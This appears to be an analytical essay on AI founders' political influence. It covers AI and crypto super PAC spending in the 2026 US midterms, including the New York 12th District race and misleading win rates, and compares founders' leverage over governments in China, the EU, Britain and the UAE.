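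The first figure comes from Sledge and the second from Stan, who took it from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The third comes from the tracker's own page, White's *Election results*, and the fourth from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The last comes from The Nation (2026). White also puts crypto's share of the $250 million at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, consistent with the second figure.

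These totals exclude most of Musk's donations because he gave to Republican committees, not to AI super PACs. He spent more than both industries' super PACs combined.

Journalists often described Leading the Future as having over $100 million, but that figure included pledges. Election filings show that its main committee had raised $75.1 million by the end of March 2026, according to Americans for Financial Reform. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October. Some of the money is also hard to trace because the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an account of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

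### New York's 12th District

The networks' biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law regulating AI developers. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent in primaries.

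Bores came second to Micah Lasher, although Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as the opposing side. A single race isn't enough to tell whether Leading the Future's attacks worked despite this or Lasher was simply the stronger candidate.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted but not a friendlier member of Congress. To illustrate with invented numbers, if its $8.1 million raised Lasher's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and he votes differently from Bores on one important AI bill in ten, then the money changed 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 of a vote on the average such bill. That is $270 million per vote changed. Bores might have had more influence by writing bills than by voting on them, but the spending still makes little sense as a way to change one member's vote. It makes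 more sense as a warning to other legislators.

It may not have worked as a warning either. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

### The November results

Both networks became more cautious after June. By Sledge's count, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Stan reports that Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. According to Hashim and Irwin, its general election spending included $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, an odd choice because he was a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

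White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning to one party. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which AI or crypto super PACs had spent money. The industries' side lost nine of them. The super PACs put $74.7 million into losing campaigns in these races and $28.3 million into winning ones.

Those dollar figures provide very little information about AI, because $64 million of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto groups that tried and failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio. The table leaves out crypto and shows where AI groups spent money.

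| Competitive race | AI groups' spending | Result for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary; later $612,000 against her | Lost |
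| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in his primary; later $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Won |

These groups had different goals. Public First's network paid for the Alabama spending and supported Ricketts, so the pro-regulation side had losses too. In North Carolina, Leading the Future helped Buckhout win her primary, and then the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules, spent against her. The safety groups' clearest success was Rutinel, who had sponsored an early state AI law in Colorado.

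Even the amount spent in South Carolina is uncertain. Gioino counts $2.7 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm alone, while Stan counts $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to the network. By either count, it was the most the AI groups spent on a competitive race that autumn. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

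Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that all nine losing candidates in White's count were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Most of them might have lost with or without the AI industry's help. The results therefore show that the money couldn't overcome a bad year for Republicans, but not that it had no effect. Voters' rejection of data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day is better evidence that they had turned against the industry itself.

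Spending was always less likely to sway the general election than the primaries. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of its persuasive effect in general elections was zero, because most voters had already chosen a party. They found effects in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and voters know less about them. That fits the networks' decision to spend most of their money before the summer, although the New York race shows that spending can fail in primaries too.

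### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs like to publish their win rates. Fairshake, the main crypto network, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donor who backed the same 74 favourites and picked at random in the other 18 would expect to win 83 of 92 races, or 90%. Backing favourites and chance therefore explain all but at most two points of Fairshake's success rate.

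The AI networks' high win rates in the primaries do not show that voters support their policies, because the two networks want opposite policies. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and one had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

Supporting a candidate who is likely to win can be worth the money, because it may earn the donor gratitude, or at least access, once the candidate is in Congress. The win rate doesn't measure whether the donor gained that access.

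### Legislators who never face an attack

Election results also don't show when legislators change their behaviour to avoid becoming a target. White thinks the crypto industry's power in Congress comes largely from this fear. Fairshake claimed credit when Brown lost his seat in 2024, and the following July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry wanted. But Trump wanted it too, so the industry's money may have made little difference.

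A rough calculation suggests most legislators have little to fear. At $8 million a target, the $28.4 million that Leading the Future had spent by October would pay for only three attacks like the one on Bores. Suppose 100 legislators are thinking of supporting a strict AI bill, and an attack raises a legislator's chance of losing by 20 percentage points. If the network picks its three targets at random, the average supporter's risk rises by only 0.6 points. If it always picks the bill's three leading sponsors, their risk rises by 20 points each, while the other 97 face no added risk.

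Fear should therefore discourage legislators from leading on AI regulation more than from voting for it. That could still matter a lot, since a bill without a determined sponsor may never reach a vote. The effect is nearly impossible to observe, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has no reason to announce it. Measuring it would require comparing bills drafted before and after the super PACs appeared, and even then any difference could reflect rapid changes in opinion about AI that had other causes.

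Any fear politicians had of tech money has probably declined. Brown's return to the Senate showed that a politician can survive $64 million in opposition spending. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI and using Musk's money as an argument against his opponent. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted donating to Leading the Future. These admissions are fairly credible because donors usually have an incentive to exaggerate their influence.

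### Election money and access

Direct access to Trump seems to have produced more for the founders than election spending did. After more than a year, the super PAC Leading the Future still seemed far from getting the national rulebook it wanted. Founders who spoke to Trump appear to have helped delay or weaken federal oversight within days or weeks. Trump can issue an executive order on his own, but a law needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and a super PAC can at best replace a few members every two years.

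The founders who gave Trump the most money didn't get the most from him. Huang had given only $1 million by Public Citizen's count, yet he won permission to sell chips to China and helped to shape the White House accord. Musk gave a hundred times as much and couldn't change the Abu Dhabi deal. The Brockmans' $25 million didn't stop Trump from postponing an order that OpenAI supported. A modest donation may help a founder gain access, but another $20 million doesn't seem to add much. These are only a few cases, though, and nobody knows how Trump would have treated Huang if he had given nothing.

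Some founders are also spending on state elections. Meta set aside $65 million to elect friendly state officials in 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. This may be better value than spending on a Senate race, because state campaigns are cheaper and get less attention, and states have passed most of the AI rules that the industry wants Congress to override.

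Access is also unreliable, because it depends on who holds office. A later president can cancel an executive order on the first day, and the White House accord is not binding. From January 2027, Democrats will run the committees that write federal law, an outcome that the founder who spent the most on the election had tried to prevent.

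## Founders and the state in China, Europe and the Gulf

If Musk backs the losing side in the midterms, the main consequence for him is a less friendly Congress. A Chinese founder who publicly annoys the government risks far more. Comparing countries therefore helps show how much of a founder's influence comes from the person and how much from surrounding institutions.

### Jack Ma and the halted share sale

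Jack Ma, who founded the e-commerce company Alibaba and controlled its financial affiliate, Ant Group, spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. According to a translation on the blog Interconnected, he called the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank risk, a "seniors club" and accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral. He also said regulators shouldn't manage an airport the way they manage a railway station. He said he had been torn about whether to speak.

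The night before the speech, Ant had priced a share sale of about $35 billion, which Axios' *How we got here* (2020) describes as the biggest ever planned. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives for an interview, and published draft rules that would make online lenders put more of their own money into loans. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the stock exchange suspended the listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the interview and a change in the regulatory environment, but not the speech.

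The speech probably mattered. China's securities regulator had cleared the sale only three days before Ma spoke, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that President Xi Jinping personally ordered the halt. But officials had good reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of loans, mostly with other people's money. It would probably have faced tighter rules eventually. Ma's speech explains the timing and harshness of the response better than it explains the rules themselves.

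Ma's voting power did not protect him. In January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. He spoke at Ant's 20th anniversary in December 2024, and Chen (2024), in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*, still described the speech as rare.

Two months later, on 17 February 2025, Xi invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a televised meeting in Beijing. A photograph in The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025) shows Pony Ma of Tencent and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, at the meeting. In April, China passed a law to support private companies, but the government had published a draft the previous October, so the idea didn't come from the meeting.

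Xi had been in charge throughout, and founders had gained no new legal protection since 2020. The government's needs had changed, because the economy was weak and American chip controls had made private technology companies more valuable to it. In China, the finding that leaders matter most in autocracies applies much more to Xi than to founders, whom he can summon.

### Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek

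Liang launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export. This let Liang do expensive research without a state grant or investors who wanted a product quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

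Other Chinese companies were very close to DeepSeek, although R1 looked like one outsider's achievement. Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that it said matched o1, on the same day as R1. Alibaba had previewed a reasoning model two months earlier. Without Liang, a Chinese model about as good as o1 would probably have appeared within months. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was also narrowing. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Stanford figures that put it at 2.7% in 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on various tests in mid-2023.

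Liang probably had more effect on how Chinese companies release their models. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published much of its method. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, had argued that closed models were better, but weeks after R1's release Baidu said its next model would be open. Moonshot also began giving away its main models that year. But Alibaba had been doing so since 2023, so Liang accelerated an existing practice.

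Liang took outside money only in 2026, on terms that few founders could get. In the first round, in June, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up, according to *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, a Reuters story published by Emirates 24/7. Only the state's AI investment fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Liang supplied about 20 billion of the round's 51 billion yuan.

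In July Liang suspended a second funding round, partly out of frustration at online reports of remarks attributed to him, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The remarks, which Bloomberg couldn't verify, were about China's reliance on Nvidia and its persistent lag behind the United States. By October the company had still raised $15 billion, nearly twice its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Afterwards Liang still held about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, by the calculation in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

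State-owned investors reportedly supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*), but they got no votes. The state AI fund reportedly invested about 980 million yuan (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*) when the company was worth around 330 billion yuan, so it bought only roughly 0.3%.

But the Chinese government can influence DeepSeek without owning shares. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, which delayed the model. Liang may have wanted to try Huawei's chips anyway, but the episode suggests he takes official advice seriously even when it slows DeepSeek down.

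### Travel bans and a cancelled sale

The clearest limits on Chinese AI founders concern where they can go and whom they can sell to. Some are published rules, while others are known only from anonymous sources.

| Date | Restriction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI leaders should avoid travelling to the United States | Informal guidance |
| March 2025 | Some DeepSeek employees hand in their passports | Unclear whether the company or the state decided |
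| March 2026 | Manus's two founders may not leave China | Order during an investigation |
| April 2026 | Meta must undo its purchase of Manus | Published decision |
| April 2026 | Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance must refuse American capital unless they get clearance | Reported instruction |
| May 2026 | Top researchers at more private companies hand in their passports | Mix of company policy and official guidance |
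| September 2026 | People who break technology export rules may face an exit ban | Published regulation |
| September 2026 | Some founders' and executives' families need approval to travel | Reported instruction |

The early guidance allowed urgent trips. Liang turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to The Decoder. The regulation of September 2026 covers violations that endanger industrial or technological security. Officials said it wouldn't affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). There is no blanket ban on founders. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that those affected need permission for each trip, and that it is unclear how many families this covers.

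Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in Beijing, moved to Singapore in mid-2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April, after Manus's staff had joined Meta and its investors had been paid, the agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. Gordon's *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026) suggests that Beijing was reacting to the company's obvious attempt to stop being Chinese. By September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Zuckerberg's control of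 Meta didn't save the deal, because the Chinese government had power over the people he had hired.

### Arthur Mensch and the EU AI Act

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded the French AI company Mistral in spring 2023 with two researchers from Meta. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding rules for the general-purpose models that companies like Mistral build. Mensch argued publicly that the law should cover products that use AI, not the underlying models, which he compared to programming languages.

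Mistral had an unusually good connection to the French government through Cédric O, an early adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until May 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, without penalties at first. The dispute over this proposal nearly prevented agreement on the EU's AI Act, but negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

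| Issue | What Mensch or the three governments wanted | What the Act says |
|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | Uses of AI, not models | Both |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Codes of conduct | Binding duties on documentation, copyright and training data, with codes to show how to comply |
| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The most powerful models | No separate, stricter tier | Extra testing, security and incident reporting for models with "systemic risk" |
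| Openly released models | Light treatment | Exempt from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

Mensch and the French government lost on the main point, but the details favored Mistral. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is commonly estimated as 6 × the model's parameters × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters, so even with 8 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. At the time, the strictest rules would mainly have affected OpenAI and Google.

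There is some evidence that Mistral changed France's position. In early 2022, when France chaired the member states' negotiations and O was still a minister, France proposed rules for general-purpose AI. By late 2023 it was resisting them. Mistral was founded in the interval, but so was ChatGPT released, which led many governments to conclude that they needed an AI company of their own. Germany also had one, Aleph Alpha, which lobbied too. France might therefore have resisted the rules even without Mensch, though less strongly if it had had no company to protect.

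In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment, which made the argument that Mistral needed protection from American giants look weaker. France and every other member state had already voted for the Act.

In July 2025 Mensch joined dozens of European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. The rules for general-purpose models still took effect that August, and Mistral signed the code of practice on complying with them, which Meta refused to sign. The EU gained the power to fine model developers a year later. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. This gave Mensch part of what he had asked for. But much larger companies had asked for it too, and the technical standards that businesses needed weren't ready, so another executive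 could probably have taken his place in the campaign easily.

### Britain's safety summit

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Hassabis, Altman and Amodei in Downing Street. Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host the world's first summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park that November, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. Musk also attended, and Sunak interviewed him on stage afterwards.

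The founders probably helped to persuade Sunak that the danger was worth a summit, but they weren't the only ones. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected AI researchers, had left Google at the start of May to warn about the technology. Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon became head of the government's AI taskforce, had published a widely read essay in April calling for a slower race. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a distinctive role after leaving the EU. A summit would still have been fairly likely if the three founders had stayed away, but fewer people would have taken it seriously without their companies there.

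The summit's most lasting result was a government institute that tests advanced models. The companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but no law required them to. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access. The institute has since tested many important models, but it still depends largely on the developers' cooperation.

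Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill for them by the end of 2025. Instead it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This may reflect the founders' influence, but ministers also reportedly didn't want to clash with the Trump administration, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

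Hassabis has less freedom than his access suggests, because he works for Google. DeepMind's founders reportedly made it a condition of the 2014 sale that Google wouldn't use their technology for weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its own pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new policy. He cited a more dangerous world, so he may have changed his mind. But if he had wanted to refuse a military contract, as Amodei did, Google would have made the final decision.

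### Sheikh Tahnoun, founder and official

In the United Arab Emirates, the main AI investor, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is part of the government. He is the president's brother, the national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He also chairs the AI company G42, the state-backed technology fund MGX and Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign wealth fund. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in three competing companies.

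Tahnoun has nearly every kind of power at home, so he doesn't have to lobby his own government, but he depends on the United States for chips. G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

Trump hosted Tahnoun at the White House in March 2025, and the Emirates then promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company backed by Tahnoun had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Trump said he knew nothing about it. The purchase came before the American government approved the Abu Dhabi data centres, so it could have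 influenced that decision. The promised investment and the wish to keep Huawei out of the Gulf could also explain the approval.

Tahnoun may be more replaceable than his titles suggest, because oil money and centralised power seem to matter more than his enthusiasm for AI. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, before G42 existed, and the president could give another relative the same money and offices. Saudi Arabia, which has similar wealth and a similar system of government, adopted much the same strategy in May 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the AI company Humain with himself as chairman, though the Saudis may partly have been copying their neighbour.

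### Comparing the cases

| Founder | Access to leaders | Ability to refuse the state | Ability to change law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, China | Good before the speech, restored by 2025 | Very little | None visible; stricter rules followed his criticism |
| Liang, China | Good since R1 | Probably little | None visible |
| Mensch, France and the EU | Excellent in Paris, weaker in Brussels | Probably considerable, but no public test | Some, with the help of three governments |
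| Hassabis, Britain | Excellent | Depends on Google | Influenced the agenda, but Britain has passed no frontier AI law |
| Tahnoun, UAE | Holds office himself | Not a separate party at home; limited against Washington | Considerable at home |

All five have had access to their countries' leaders, so access can't explain why their influence differs so much. They differ more in what happens when they disagree with the government. Amodei could sue the Pentagon, win in one court and still sell shares to the public. Ma lost control of Ant. Mensch's government supported him but needed other countries' votes to change a European law.

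This suggests that courts and divided governments protect founders who refuse a government's demands, but also make it harder for founders to get laws changed. Five cases can't establish this, because the countries also differ in wealth, in whether they can buy advanced chips and in how close their companies are to the frontier. Three yes-or-no differences alone give eight combinations, more than five founders can cover. The cases also aren't independent, since American chip controls shaped events in both China and the Gulf, and three founders of American-owned laboratories helped set Britain's agenda.

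Secrecy makes the comparison less fair. Journalists can often find out who asked a minister for what in Paris and London, but usually can't in Beijing and Abu Dhabi. A Chinese founder who quietly talked an official out of a rule would therefore look powerless in the table.

Comparing one company before and after a change avoids some of these problems. Manus kept the same founders when it moved from Beijing to Singapore, so the move was a rough test of whether founders can escape a government by changing their company's legal home. Xiao and Ji could not. They were still Chinese citizens and went back to Beijing when officials called them. A founder who started abroad, with no staff or family in China, might have been harder to stop.
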